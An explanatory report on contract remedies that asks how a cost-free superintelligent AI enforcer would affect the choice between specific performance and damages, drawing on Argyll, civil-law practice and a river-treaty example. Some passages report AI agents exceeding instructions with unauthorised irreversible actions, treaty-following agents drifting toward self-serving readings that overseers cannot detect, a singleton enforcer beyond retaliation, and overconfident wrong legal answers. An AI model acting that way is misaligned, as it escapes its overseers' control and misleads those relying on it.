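# Specific performance or money compensation when an AI enforcer can compel performance at no cost

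## Specific performance, money compensation and the imagined AI enforcer

Specific performance is a court order that someone who has broken a contract do what they promised. The usual alternative is money compensation, mostly expectation damages, a sum meant to leave the promisee (the party owed performance) as well off as performance would have. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries treat money as the normal remedy and specific performance as the exception, partly because compelling people to act is harder and more intrusive than compelling them to pay. A superintelligent AI system that could cheaply make any promisor, even a state, do exactly what it promised would remove that practical reason. The question is how much of the preference for money would remain. That question matters most between states, where courts today have little means of compelling anything.

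A sale of wheat shows how the remedies differ. A farmer agrees to deliver 100 tonnes at £200 a tonne, the market price rises to £250 before the delivery date, and the farmer sells the crop to someone else. Specific performance would require the farmer to deliver 100 tonnes to the original buyer for £20,000. Expectation damages would be £5,000, the extra the buyer must pay for the same wheat elsewhere. If the buyer can find wheat elsewhere, either remedy leaves them in much the same position.

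### How an order becomes coercion

If the farmer ignores the order to deliver, that is contempt of court, which the court can punish with a fine or prison. *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd*, printed in Estates Gazette, is a 1997 House of Lords decision about a supermarket chain that had closed a shop in breach of its lease. In it, Lord Hoffmann called contempt a "quasi-criminal procedure" and the only means a court has of enforcing such an order. He thought it a poor way to make anyone run a shop. No official supervises the defendant. Lord Hoffmann quoted an earlier judge, Megarry J, who said that people normally perform because they realise that disobedience may bring punishment.

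If a debtor refuses to pay a money judgment, officers of the court can seize and sell goods, take money out of a bank account or put a charge on land without the debtor's help. A few acts can also be done without the promisor. For example, if the seller of a house will not sign the deed, an English court can appoint someone else to sign. But most acts need the promisor, or at least the promisor's staff and equipment. Lando and Rose (2000) argued in *On Specific Performance in Civil Law and Enforcement Costs* that damages require only the extraction of a payment, while specific performance requires forcing a party to act, which they judged "more difficult and more coercive".

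Damages also compel the promisor. Someone who would rather neither deliver the wheat nor pay the £5,000 has to do one of them, and if they do neither, officers can take the money from their bank account. The choice is between compelling an act and compelling a payment. An objection to compulsion in general therefore counts against both remedies, and an objection to compulsion favours money only if it is specific to compelling acts.

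### When courts order performance

The common-law rule comes from a division between courts. The common-law courts awarded damages, and a successful claimant had a right to them. The Court of Chancery, which administered a separate body of rules known as equity, could order performance, but only at its discretion. By the nineteenth century, orthodox doctrine held that Chancery had this power in order to do justice where the common-law remedies were inadequate. This led to the adequacy rule, under which a court will not order specific performance where damages are an adequate remedy. Lord Hoffmann acknowledged that this history may have been tidied up later.

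Whether damages are adequate depends mainly on whether money will buy a substitute. Courts regard every plot of land as unique, so they will usually order the seller to transfer it. They have also ordered the transfer of works of art and rare ships. For wheat or petrol they ordinarily award damages, because the buyer can go to another seller. The American Uniform Commercial Code is a little looser and lets a court order delivery where "the goods are unique or in other proper circumstances".

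The English case *Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum* (1974) shows that the availability of a substitute can matter more than whether the goods are unique. VIP had agreed to supply all of Sky's petrol and diesel at fixed prices. During the shortages that followed the 1973 oil crisis, VIP ended the contract on the ground that Sky had exceeded its credit terms. Petrol is not a unique good, but Sky had no prospect of finding another supplier and would have gone out of business without fuel, so Goulding J ordered VIP to keep supplying it. The order was temporary, meant to hold the position until a later date, so it is only modest authority for compelling a party to perform a whole contract. It is good authority for the idea behind the rule, that damages are adequate when the buyer can use them to buy a substitute.

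Adequate damages are only one reason a court may refuse specific performance. In the Court of Appeal's 1995 decision in the supermarket case, *Co-Operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd*, Millett LJ said that equitable relief is available "where it is appropriate and not otherwise", and that the adequacy of damages is one thing that makes it inappropriate. Lord Hoffmann, in the Estates Gazette report, cited a judge who refused to order a town corporation to keep an airfield open and found it unnecessary to decide whether damages would have been adequate. The case for money thus rests on two separate claims, that money is good enough for the promisee and that compelling performance is undesirable. Free enforcement bears directly only on the second claim.

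By contrast, civil-law systems, which descend from Roman law and cover most of continental Europe, treat performance as the normal remedy. According to Lord Hoffmann, a claimant in France, Germany or Scotland is prima facie entitled to performance and is confined to damages only in exceptional cases. The present French rule, which French Business Law's *Article 1221 of the French Civil Code* gives in translation, allows a creditor who has served formal notice to pursue performance in kind unless performance is impossible or there is a "manifest disproportion" between its cost to a debtor in good faith and its benefit to the creditor. Both exceptions concern the performance itself rather than the difficulty of enforcing the order.

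It is doubtful that the different starting points matter much in practice. Lord Hoffmann expected civil-law judges to weigh much the same considerations as English judges, though he said he had not investigated this. Lando and Rose did investigate, and found that claimants in civil-law countries almost never ask for specific performance. Of the three countries whose enforcement rules they studied, Denmark did not enforce it, France enforced it weakly, and Germany appeared to enforce it more strictly. They took the German result as a sign that the costs enforcement imposes on claimants are important. The French evidence is old. In 2000 the civil code still turned a failure to do something into a duty to pay damages, and French judges got around this with the *astreinte*, a penalty that grows with each day of default. The 2016 reform introduced Article 1221, and a 2018 law added the condition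 that the debtor be in good faith.

If cost explains why claimants in civil law systems so seldom seek specific performance, free enforcement would turn a right that exists mostly in principle into one that people use, and would widen the gap between civil and common law. But many promisees, once let down, may simply prefer the money and a different supplier, which would also explain the low rate of claims.

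### Property rules and liability rules

Legal scholars describe this choice in more general terms that Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced in 1972. If a property rule protects a right, others can take it only with the holder's consent, at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others can take the right without consent if they pay a price set by a third party, usually a court. For example, a property rule protects a homeowner against would-be buyers, because the owner can refuse any offer. The owner's garden wall has only liability-rule protection against careless drivers, since a driver who knocks it down must pay compensation set by a court afterwards.

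Specific performance gives the promisee something close to a property rule, because a promisor who wants to get out has to renegotiate and buy a release. Damages give the promisee a liability rule, under which the promisor may decline to perform and pay what the court decides the performance was worth.

Even if the law compelled performance by default, not every promise would necessarily be carried out, since promisees could still sell releases and often would. The remedy determines who sets the price of getting out of a promise, which is the court under damages and the promisee under specific performance. The promisee may also refuse to name a price. But this protection depends on enforcement, and a promisee whose order the promisor can safely ignore has a property rule only on paper. In practice, that promisee is worse off than a creditor who can collect from the promisor's bank account.

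### A river treaty

The example used throughout is an upstream state that controls a dam on a river crossing its border. It has promised to release a fixed volume of water to its downstream neighbour every summer for thirty years, and the neighbour has already paid.

By paying early, the downstream state has given up the simplest protection in a long contract, which is to stop paying when the other side stops performing. From now on, each release sends away water that the upstream state could have used, and brings it nothing new except a reputation for keeping its word. Suppose a new upstream government keeps the gates shut one July. Specific performance would mean that the water crosses the border that summer. Expectation damages would mean a sum large enough to buy the water elsewhere or, if nobody has any to sell, to cover the downstream state's losses from going without. A property rule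 would require the upstream government to get its neighbour's consent before keeping the water, while a liability rule would let it keep the water and pay an amount set by a tribunal.

International law already ranks restoring the earlier situation ahead of paying compensation, but the downstream state cannot send bailiffs to enforce either remedy against the neighbour that has the dam.

Most of the argument depends on distinguishing two costs in the example. Enforcement cost is the cost of discovering that the gates are shut, drafting an order, monitoring compliance and coercing a government that resists. The cost of performance is the crops the upstream state could have irrigated, and the electricity it could have generated later in the year, if it had kept the water. Perfect enforcement would reduce enforcement cost to zero but leave the cost of performance unchanged, because upstream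 farms still couldn't use the water sent over the border.

### Where the idea of an AI enforcer comes from

The AI enforcer is a hypothetical superintelligent system with the power and the mandate to make parties carry out their voluntary agreements. The closest earlier idea is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart.

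Bostrom suggested that such a machine could "act merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", for instance by guaranteeing security, while the inhabitants pursued their own disparate goals. Keeping agreements is an obvious candidate for such a condition, although Bostrom does not mention it.

The enforcer imagined here has a far narrower mandate than a singleton might have. It collects no taxes, moves no borders, and acts only on promises that the parties chose to make. But to force a strong state to open a dam, it would have to be safe from any retaliation by that state, and this immunity is already half of what makes a singleton. The enforcer is therefore limited by its mandate rather than its power, and something has to keep that mandate narrow. Bostrom recognised that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants, as a bad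 state's neighbours may do.

The usual explanation for why rival states might want an enforcer is that they cannot bind themselves to keep the peace. Fighting destroys things, so there is almost always some settlement that both sides would prefer to war. This holds even if one side is nearly certain to win, since it could take most of what it would have won without the losses of fighting. States go to war anyway, partly because they hide or misrepresent how strong they are and partly because they cannot commit to a settlement. A rising state can promise to be moderate once it is dominant, but nothing will hold it to that promise. Its declining rival can see this and may decide to fight while it still has a chance. This is the Thucydides trap, named after the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems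 might bind themselves, likewise says that, on standard theories of international relations, nations struggle to avoid conflict indefinitely mainly because they have no reliable way to commit to peace.

Strangers within a country sign contracts with one another because they know the state will act against whoever breaks them. The hopeful argument about AI is that it could do the same for states. Rival powers would hand control of their weapons to a system that follows a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee. The American states set a partial precedent when they created a federal government over themselves and gave it command of hard power.

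All of this is speculative, since it requires AI systems that can construct and check such an arrangement and governments that trust them to do so. Inspecting a model's weights (the numbers that its training produces) is not enough to tell anyone how it will behave, and one party might secretly sabotage a system that the parties trained together. The best reply is that the parties need only enough assurance to make the deal better than the alternative, which may be very bad. That seems right, but a frightened state may strike before there is an enforcer to prevent it, because the technology that might produce one also raises the stakes of falling behind.

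Enforcement might also be expensive. *Commitment and credibility* considers a central arbitrator that verifies whether parties mean what they promise but doesn't punish anyone. Even this arbitrator might have to be vastly more capable than the systems it examines. Humans have far more neurons than salamanders, yet no human could predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain. Running the arbitrator might cost more than the parties gain from being believed. This report therefore assumes zero enforcement cost, without predicting it, in order to set aside one group of reasons against compelled performance and examine the others separately.

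Verifying sincerity would not help the downstream state much in any case. The government that signed the river treaty may have been sincere, and a perfect lie detector would have confirmed it. But over thirty summers other governments will take office and face their own droughts and voters. The downstream state needs something that acts when one of them keeps the gates shut.

### Built-in refusal and outside compulsion

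*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a way to secure compliance without an outside enforcer. It envisages AI agents that carry out the instructions of the state deploying them except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply, work through their plausible readings, and estimate how likely its conduct is to count as a breach. It would refuse if the risk were above an acceptable level, which the treaty itself might define. The treaty text is a design constraint, present before any instruction arrives, so compliance is not supposed to depend on the prospect of sanctions. An agent that complied only because breach would harm its state's interests would, on this account, still be a "henchman", ready to break the treaty whenever doing so benefited the state.

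The model for this is law-following AI, which does the same with domestic law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, explain why governments are the strongest case for it. Punishment after the event works poorly on officials because they have immunities, may be pardoned and have employers who pay their damages, so it makes sense to prevent the unlawful act instead. They also raise the concern that automated compliance resembles perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they agree with, such as traffic laws. Rules that officials have rarely enforced could suddenly have effects the legislators never intended. Treaty drafters are also used to imperfect enforcement.

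A treaty-following agent's refusal is built into the promisor's own machinery, while an external enforcer compels the promisor from outside. This makes the agent less intrusive, and *Treaty-Following AI* presents it as a way to reduce the inspections that states dislike. It also makes the agent less trustworthy to the other side, because an agent trained to please its principal may drift towards strained readings that suit its principal, and may argue for them so well that nobody can detect the flaw. A state could also route a forbidden action through another department's agents unless the treaty covered them too, and no treaty-following design covers an engineer who closes the dam's gates by hand. An external enforcer could act against the engineer, the minister who sent him, or the gates.

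Preventing a forbidden act also differs from compelling a required one, and refusal is suited to prevention. If the treaty prohibits a second dam, agents that will not design or help to build one go some way towards keeping the promise. *Treaty-Following AI* defines a treaty-following agent only by what it refuses to do, although it also mentions treaties that "constrain—or compel" what agents do. Its examples include promises to share the benefits of AI, which are promises to act. Suppose that such an agent already operates the sluices, with a standing instruction to follow the release schedule. If the new government tells it to keep the water back, it refuses and continues to release the water, so refusing amounts to performing. But if people operate the sluices and have left them shut, without asking the agent to do anything, it has nothing to refuse and the downstream fields get no water.

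An external enforcer would have to make the release happen. It could threaten the upstream government with penalties until someone opened the gates, as a court does with contempt. Or it could take over the controls and open the gates itself, as a court does when it has someone else sign the deed.

Rewording the promise as a prohibition does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the treaty provides that the upstream state shall not hold back the agreed volume. In a wet year the state could comply almost entirely by abstaining, since the river would bring the water down by itself. In a dry summer the river carries less than the agreed volume, and the state can make up the difference only by releasing water it stored months before. An enforcer that waited until July to act might find the reservoir empty. To secure the promised water, it would have to involve itself in how the upstream state runs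 its reservoir all year round.

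## Supervision, vague orders and contempt when enforcement is free

An enforcer that must monitor a reservoir all year to secure the water in July is supervising a continuing activity, which English judges have long been unwilling to do. Lord Hoffmann gave the fullest statement of their reasons in the supermarket case, *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores*. Some of those reasons would lose their force if supervision cost the court and the parties nothing, but others would still apply.

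### The supermarket in Sheffield

The Hillsborough Shopping Centre had about 25 shops. The largest was a Safeway supermarket, which brought in customers for the others. Argyll Stores, the company behind Safeway, held the unit on a 35-year lease that began in August 1979. Under clause 4(19), the keep-open covenant, it had to keep the premises "open for retail trade during the usual hours of business in the locality". Another clause restricted the shop to groceries and similar goods.

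In 1994 Argyll reviewed its business and decided to close 27 supermarkets that were losing money or earning little. The Hillsborough shop had lost about £70,000 in the previous year. In early April 1995 Argyll announced that it would close on 6 May. The landlord, Co-operative Insurance Society (CIS), wrote to protest, pointed to the covenant, asked Argyll to trade until a new tenant took over, and offered to discuss a temporary rent cut. Nobody replied, because the manager who should have dealt with the letter had lost his job in the reorganisation. Argyll closed the shop as planned and stripped out the fittings.

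CIS sued for performance of the covenant. Argyll admitted the breach and agreed to pay damages, so only the remedy was in dispute. Friedmann infers in *Economic Aspects of Damages and Specific Performance Compared* that CIS must have expected performance to be worth much more to it than damages, since it paid to litigate when it could have had damages without litigating.

Judge Maddocks heard the case in August 1995 and refused the order, following the English courts' settled practice of never ordering anyone to carry on a business. He reasoned that the threat of prison is hard to use when the defendant has to run a shop rather than perform a "single and well defined act", and that ordering someone to run a shop at a loss goes too far. Refitting this shop would also cost more than £1 million. Argyll had broken the covenant knowingly, but it had done so when the courts' practice was to award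 damages.

The Court of Appeal reversed him by two to one and ordered Argyll to trade until the lease ended in August 2014 or Argyll found someone to take it over. *Remedy of Specific Performance* (Yeo, 1998) gives the majority's reasons. Leggatt LJ and Roch LJ thought the covenant was clear enough for Argyll to know what it had to do. They thought money was inadequate because an empty anchor store would drive customers away and eventually lower the rents of the other units, and CIS could not recover its other tenants' losses. They also thought Argyll had behaved very badly. Millett LJ dissented because he feared the order would expose Argyll to unlimited losses and wanted to protect people who had signed leases relying on the settled practice. But even he thought difficulty of supervision was no longer a strong objection.

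In 1997 the House of Lords unanimously restored Judge Maddocks's decision. The Court of Appeal had suspended its order for three months so that Argyll could finish transferring the lease, the transfer went through, and the order never took effect. According to the speech in Estates Gazette, the appeal was substantially about legal costs. Argyll was never made to run the shop, so Lord Hoffmann's account of what goes wrong when a court makes a company run one is a prediction.

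### Lord Hoffmann's reasons

Judges had usually explained the practice by saying that such an order would need constant supervision. Lord Hoffmann took this to mean that the parties might keep returning to court for rulings on whether the shop was being run as ordered. Because a finding of contempt is serious, the defendant will resist it as hard as it can, so each application becomes heavy litigation, whereas an inquiry into damages happens only once.

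He also objected that managers who had wanted to close the shop would have to make every decision about it "under a sword of Damocles", knowing that a wrong guess could bring a fine, prison or public disgrace.

The covenant's wording made this worse because it did not specify how much trade Argyll had to do or how much of the floor it had to use. The majority in the Court of Appeal had assumed that Argyll, once ordered to open, would run the shop properly out of self-interest. Lord Hoffmann thought that a company in this position might well spend as little on the shop as the order allowed and invest in better shops instead. In practice Argyll would probably have avoided any risk of breaching the order or paid to be released from it, but he counted that against the order. He did not want judges to make orders that "work only if no one inquires too closely into what they mean".

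His last two reasons concern the parties. Obeying the order might cost Argyll far more than the closure cost CIS, which would let CIS demand a high price to release Argyll from it. The order would also keep two hostile companies dealing with each other through years of complaints and solicitors' letters, whereas damages would end their relationship.

Lord Hoffmann said that none of these reasons would necessarily be enough alone, but that their cumulative effect justified the practice. If free enforcement removes some of them, anyone defending the practice would have to show that the remaining reasons are sufficient, which he did not claim.

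He also allowed for exceptions, since a gross breach of personal faith, or an attempt to use the threat of non-performance as blackmail, could outweigh everything else. He contrasted the two large companies before him, whose interests were purely financial, with Victorian railway companies that took a landowner's property and then refused to build the station they had promised in return. The downstream state in the river treaty is much more like the landowner. It has paid in full and depends on the other side to do its part, so even a judge who fully agreed with the speech might order the release of the water.

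### Activities and results

Courts do order some complicated work, such as building and repairs, so Lord Hoffmann needed to explain why a supermarket was different. He distinguished orders to achieve a result from orders to carry on an activity. If the order is to repair a roof, the court can inspect the finished work once and decide whether it complies, but an order to run a shop for nineteen years leaves no finished work to inspect, and a dispute may arise in any week.

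The distinction between activities and results combines two differences that usually go together. An activity offers more occasions for dispute because it goes on for longer. It is also usually harder to specify, because people who commission a roof describe the roof, while people who want a well-run shop tend to leave the details to the shopkeeper. Lord Hoffmann treated vagueness as a separate objection and said it could also defeat an order to achieve a result.

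Free monitoring would solve the problem of having to check performance many times, but not the problem of vagueness. An enforcer that can check at no cost whether the shop is open at ten o'clock on a given Tuesday can do so every day until 2014, which turns the activity into a long series of small results. On this view the river treaty is easier to enforce than the covenant, even though it lasts almost as long as the whole lease, because "release this volume each summer" describes thirty results that a gauge at the border can measure. A promise to manage the dam "with due regard to downstream needs" would be an activity in the troublesome sense, however many gauges were installed.

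### Which costs disappear

Enforcement cost includes delay as well as detection, orders, monitoring and coercion. Friedmann observes that specific performance can rarely secure performance on time, because the date has usually passed by the time a court makes the order. An enforcer that detects the closed gates within minutes and acts the same day would remove most of this delay, which matters a great deal to a farmer who needs water in July.

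Free enforcement would not remove the cost of performance. If the Sheffield shop had gone on losing £70,000 a year for the nineteen years left on the lease, obeying the order would have cost Argyll about £1.3 million in losses, on top of more than £1 million for refitting. Courts could still make the wrong order, and the parties would still bargain afterwards, with the promisor trying to buy its release. Someone would also have to maintain the enforcer between breaches, with all the power it needs to act on the next one.

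Free enforcement would remove the expense of repeated hearings, which is almost entirely an enforcement cost. It would not reduce the danger that performance costs more than it is worth. The objections based on contempt, vagueness and hostility are each partly about enforcement cost, so it would only partly answer them. Friedmann divides Lord Hoffmann's reasons into non-economic ones (supervision, the heavy hand of contempt, the oppressiveness of trading under threat) and economic ones (the loss-making business and the claimant's enrichment). Free enforcement weakens mainly the non-economic reasons and leaves the economic ones intact, although one might expect a fall in cost to do the reverse.

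Damages also become easier to assess. A system able to watch a shop for nineteen years could presumably also estimate how much an empty supermarket lowers nearby rents, which Judge Maddocks accepted might be difficult. Free enforcement removes a disadvantage that has affected compelled performance more than damages, but that does not show that performance is the better remedy.

### Watching the shop and reading the lease

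Suppose Argyll had reopened under an order, and the AI enforcer could monitor the tills, delivery records and shop floor. It would detect at once if the doors were locked on a weekday afternoon. CIS would not need to send anyone to count the staff. Most disputes about what happened would be avoided, and there would be no conflicting affidavits about whether the shelves were bare in March.

Managers could also ask in advance. If closing the fish counter might breach the order, the enforcer could tell them within seconds, and much of the fear that Lord Hoffmann described comes from having to guess. The threat would still be there. But it need not be so heavy, because a penalty has to be large partly to make up for the chance of escaping it. If running the shop badly saves Argyll £70,000 a year and CIS can prove it only one time in ten, a fine has to exceed £700,000 to remove the temptation.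 If detection is certain, anything over £70,000 will do. (Closing the shop altogether is another matter. Anyone could see that it was shut, and contempt was heavy there simply because the court had no other tool.)

So better monitoring resolves most of the objection about supervision. But managers would have to ask permission to run their own shop, perhaps several times a day, and an enforcer that can inspect the shop at no cost can inspect it constantly.

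Vague orders are a harder problem. Suppose Argyll reopens a quarter of the floor with three staff and sells only tinned food. Even with complete information about the shop, the enforcer still has to decide whether this amounts to keeping "the demised premises open for retail trade". Evidence about the lease might help. The enforcer could read the correspondence from 1979 and compare hundreds of similar leases, and if both sides shared an understanding of the phrase, it would be more likely than any judge to find it. But perhaps neither side ever thought about a shop of that kind, in which case the enforcer would be adding to the agreement.

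A court must decide whether the tenant is in breach before it can award damages too, but Lord Hoffmann held that a term can be certain enough to support damages and still too uncertain to support an order. A court that awards damages looks back at what the tenant did and decides how much it owes, whereas an order makes the tenant act on its own reading of the term first and risk punishment if the court later disagrees. An enforcer that gives binding answers in advance would remove most of this difference. Its answer could still be wrong, or the question could have no right answer and the tenant would have to obey anyway.

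*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) divides clauses along similar lines. It proposes attaching legal instruments to AI agents, so that software checks each act against them at the moment the agent acts. The proposal separates deterministic clauses, which a program can check mechanically, from clauses that need an evaluation of meaning. "The usual hours of business" could nearly be a deterministic clause, but the duty in the same covenant to dress the windows "in a suitable manner" would need an evaluation of meaning. The paper leaves empirical validation open, so it is better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of a solution.

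### Where performance is already the rule

Legal systems that treat performance as the default remedy have had to find ways to enforce it with ordinary courts. In France a judge can attach an *astreinte*, the penalty that grows with each day of default, to almost any order. The judge does not then supervise the debtor. The creditor later asks the court to fix the sum due, and if the penalty was provisional the judge may reduce it in light of the debtor's conduct and difficulties. The money goes to the creditor and is separate from damages. The court still has to decide whether the debtor complied, but it can do much of this in retrospect, with no finding of contempt at stake. The *astreinte* is a milder sanction than the contempt power Lord Hoffmann had, so it weakens his argument to the extent that the argument depends on English procedure.

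German courts enforce an order to act differently depending on whether someone other than the debtor could do the act. If someone else could, the court authorises the creditor to have it done at the debtor's expense, under section 887 of the Code of Civil Procedure. If only the debtor can do it, section 888 applies, and the court pressures the debtor with penalties, which WIPO's *An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges* puts at up to €25,000 for each violation, or with detention of up to six months. The act must also depend "exclusively on the will of the debtor", according to an English version of section 888 reproduced by the Russian law institute M-Logos. In patent cases, according to WIPO, courts use this power mainly to make infringers hand over information and accounts.

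Section 887 covers acts that a third party can perform, so an AI enforcer that could operate a dam, keep a set of books or run a supermarket would bring many more acts under it. The upstream government would not have to be threatened into opening the gates if the enforcer could open them and send it the bill. Section 888 would be left with acts that count only if the promisor does them, such as a minister's signature or a vote in a legislature.

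Neither country has much experience of long, closely supervised orders. Lando and Rose found that claimants there rarely ask for specific performance, so the courts have seldom had to cope with the stream of applications that Lord Hoffmann predicted. This may mean that the problem is exaggerated, or just that few claimants test it.

Quebec courts have at least tested the order itself. Quebec's private law is civil law, but Jukier, in *Taking Specific Performance Seriously*, describes how its judges long refused to order performance because they had borrowed the injunction from the common law and assumed that its common law restrictions still applied. Several judges abandoned this view in the 1980s. In 1988 the Quebec Superior Court decided *Construction Belcourt v Golden Griddle Pancake House*, in which a tenant had closed a loss-making restaurant after promising to keep it open. Jukier calls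 the facts virtually identical to those of *Argyll*. Justice Steinberg ordered the tenant to reopen and perform the obligation it had freely accepted. The two courts thus reached opposite results with much the same means of enforcement, since Quebec also used an injunction. The cost of enforcement therefore cannot explain the difference, which has more to do with whether a judge thinks of performance as something the promisee already owns.

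Under the Specific Relief Act 1963, Indian courts had a discretion much like that of English courts, and usually ordered performance only where money was inadequate or the loss was hard to measure. A 2018 amendment provides that the court "shall" enforce specific performance, subject to exceptions. The court will not compel performance where the promisee has already obtained it from someone else at the promisor's expense, where the contract depends on the parties' personal qualifications, or where the contract is by its nature terminable. It also will not compel performance that involves "a continuous duty which the court cannot supervise". Claimants must also show that they have performed their own side of the contract, or have always been ready and willing to do so.

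The exception for continuous duties more or less keeps the rule in *Argyll* in a statute that otherwise rejects the English approach. Parliament changed the default but kept this exception, which suggests that the difficulty of supervision is real and not just a habit of common-law judges. But the wording ties the exception to what the court can supervise. A court with an AI enforcer could supervise almost all continuous duties, so the exception would shrink without any amendment to the Act. A tenant in Delhi might then have to keep a loss-making shop open on facts where an English judge, who has several other reasons for refusing, would still award damages. The exception for personal qualifications would not shrink in the same way, because it does not depend only on what a court can observe.

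### Cars that will not start

Some American lenders who finance cars for people with poor credit install a starter-interrupt device, which lets the lender send a signal that stops the engine from starting. Sending the signal costs almost nothing, while repossessing a car requires a tow truck and a driver. The device is one of the few existing examples of coercion at close to zero cost, although it enforces payment of a money debt rather than performance of a promised act.

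In August 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, sued the loan servicer USASF Servicing, alleging that it had wrongly disabled borrowers' cars thousands of times, including when the borrowers were not in default. These allegations concern one company, and a count of wrongful activations does not give an error rate without the number of rightful ones. They still help show where the errors come from. The device stopped the car from starting each time, and the mistake was in the decision that the borrower had defaulted.

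Expensive enforcement gives people a reason to check first. A lender who has to pay for a tow truck will probably look at the account before sending it, and one who needs a court order has to prove the default to somebody else. A lender who can disable the car remotely can act at once, leaving the borrower to prove any mistake afterwards, possibly while stranded. An AI enforcer would have no stake in the debt, which is an important difference. But making enforcement free would also remove many of the steps at which a person now looks at the case and notices that something is wrong.

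Cheap enforcement is likely to be used more often, so the number of mistakes can rise even if the error rate falls. A court that makes 1,000 orders and gets 5 per cent of them wrong makes 50 mistakes, while an AI enforcer that acts 100,000 times with an error rate of 0.5 per cent makes 500.

### How precise current systems are

The argument has assumed that enforcement is precise as well as free. The failures of present AI systems show which kinds of precision do not come automatically with general ability, though they cannot refute the hypothesis of a superintelligent enforcer. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI in the first quarter of 2026 on 60 short cases in Indian contract law, based on real disputes with the names removed. They told each system to answer as a senior judge and give a verdict,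 the statutory authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

Ten of the cases concerned specific relief and the 2018 amendment. ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments influence the systems' answers more than the newer statute does, though they accept that their test cannot establish the cause. The scores only weakly support this explanation, because each system got just one more right on the ten questions about damages and contract terms, which the study included as settled law.

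The confidence scores are more worrying for anyone who wants an automatic enforcer. Meta AI rated its confidence at 9 or 10 for all 19 of its wrong answers, and ChatGPT did so for four of its seven. John and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to deliver a definitive verdict may have raised the scores. Even so, an enforcer that acted when its confidence was high and asked a human when it was low would have asked too rarely.

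One question concerned a buyer who gets the promised performance from somebody else and sues for the cost. The amended Act requires at least 30 days' written notice first, but Perplexity gave a nonexistent "7-day cure period". Better retrieval of the statute would probably fix this kind of error. Another question was whether the amendment applies to contracts made before it. The Supreme Court of India held in 2022 that it was strictly prospective, but recalled that judgment in late 2024. Meta AI answered as if the point were settled, with a confidence of 10. The accurate answer, even from a far more intelligent system, was that the point was unsettled, so an enforcer that compelled a party to perform an older contract would have been making Indian law.

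An AI enforcer must also stay within its mandate, and knowing the law does not guarantee that it will. Blycha and colleagues point to published incidents in which deployed AI agents exceeded their instructions and took unauthorised, irreversible actions. They argue that anyone who deploys an agent now should foresee such harm. These incidents do not show how often agents fail, but an enforcer limited only by its mandate would need to fail very rarely.

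A mistaken order to perform can be harder to undo than a mistaken award of damages. If the enforcer misreads the treaty and sends too much water over the border in July, no later ruling can bring the water back. If it instead makes the upstream state pay too much in damages, the downstream state can return the excess with interest. The downstream state can fairly answer that crops lost because the enforcer wrongly refused to act cannot be recovered either. The risk of error therefore favours money only where a wrongly compelled act would do more lasting harm than a wrongly excused breach.

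## Whether money can replace the promised act

Even if a tribunal sets the right sum, money may not replace the water. Critics of the common-law preference for money say that expectation damages often fall short of their aim, and that courts should order performance whenever promisees ask for it. However, a superintelligent enforcer could correct many of the shortfalls they describe, which would make damages a better remedy too.

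### Why damages fall short

Schwartz argued in *The Case for Specific Performance* (1979) that damages undercompensate promisees more often than people suppose. A buyer whose seller backs out has to find another seller and negotiate a new deal. This mostly takes time rather than money, and a court will struggle to value a manager's lost week. The buyer, especially a consumer, may also be frustrated and angry, and the law provides no compensation for that. In the wheat example, the £5,000 covers the difference in price but not the days spent phoning other farmers.

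The promisee may also value the thing above its market price. Ulen (1984), in *The Efficiency of Specific Performance*, gives the example of someone who agrees to pay $100,000 for a house that is worth $115,000 to them. Suppose the seller refuses to complete the sale and similar houses still cost $100,000. A court that compares the contract price with the market price will find no loss. That is correct if a similar house would suit the buyer equally well, because they can buy one and still gain $15,000. But if the buyer wanted this house because it is next door to their mother's, they have lost $15,000, perhaps without anyone else knowing.

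Ulen concluded that courts should routinely order specific performance unless the contract provides another remedy. To get out of the sale, the seller would then have to offer the buyer enough to give up the house, and no judge would need to guess at the $115,000. Ulen assumed that two parties who already have a contract can resolve a breach more cheaply than a court can. He expected people to make more contracts, at lower cost, if they could count on performance.

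Schwartz later co-wrote an article with Daniel Markovits that *Do the Right Thing* (Lewinsohn-Zamir 2014) cites as a defence of expectation damages as the default. Even Schwartz did not think his 1979 arguments settled the matter, though they still have to be answered.

### What a request for performance reveals

Schwartz argued that courts should let promisees choose between specific performance and damages. A promisor who performs under compulsion may do the job badly, which the promisee may find hard to prove, and work that takes months needs watching. Lawsuits are also slow, so most people would rather buy elsewhere at once and sue for the money later. Schwartz reasoned that anyone who asks for performance despite these drawbacks must expect damages to be inadequate. Promisees also know their own losses, and the people they are dealing with, better than judges do.

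But a promisee's choice of performance is informative because performance has drawbacks, and nearly all of them are enforcement costs. If an AI enforcer watches the work, detects defects and acts the same day, a promisee loses nothing by asking for performance, so the request is no longer good evidence that money would be inadequate. This weakens Schwartz's reason for believing that promisees need performance, even though free enforcement makes it more attractive to them.

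Some promisees would demand performance only to make the promisor pay them to give it up. In an example of Schwartz's, a buyer has agreed to pay $100 for a widget, a second buyer then offers the seller $130, and the market price settles at $115. Damages of $15 would let the first buyer get another widget, but a buyer who can insist on performance can demand $20 to drop the claim, taking $5 of the seller's extra profit. Schwartz replied that a seller can usually buy a second widget for $115 and deliver that, which leaves nothing to negotiate over. This is still true when enforcement is free. For cases where the seller would find it harder than the buyer to replace the widget, he argued that a believable threat to sue would generally cost the buyer more than the buyer could gain from it. That argument fails when enforcement is free, because the threat costs nothing.

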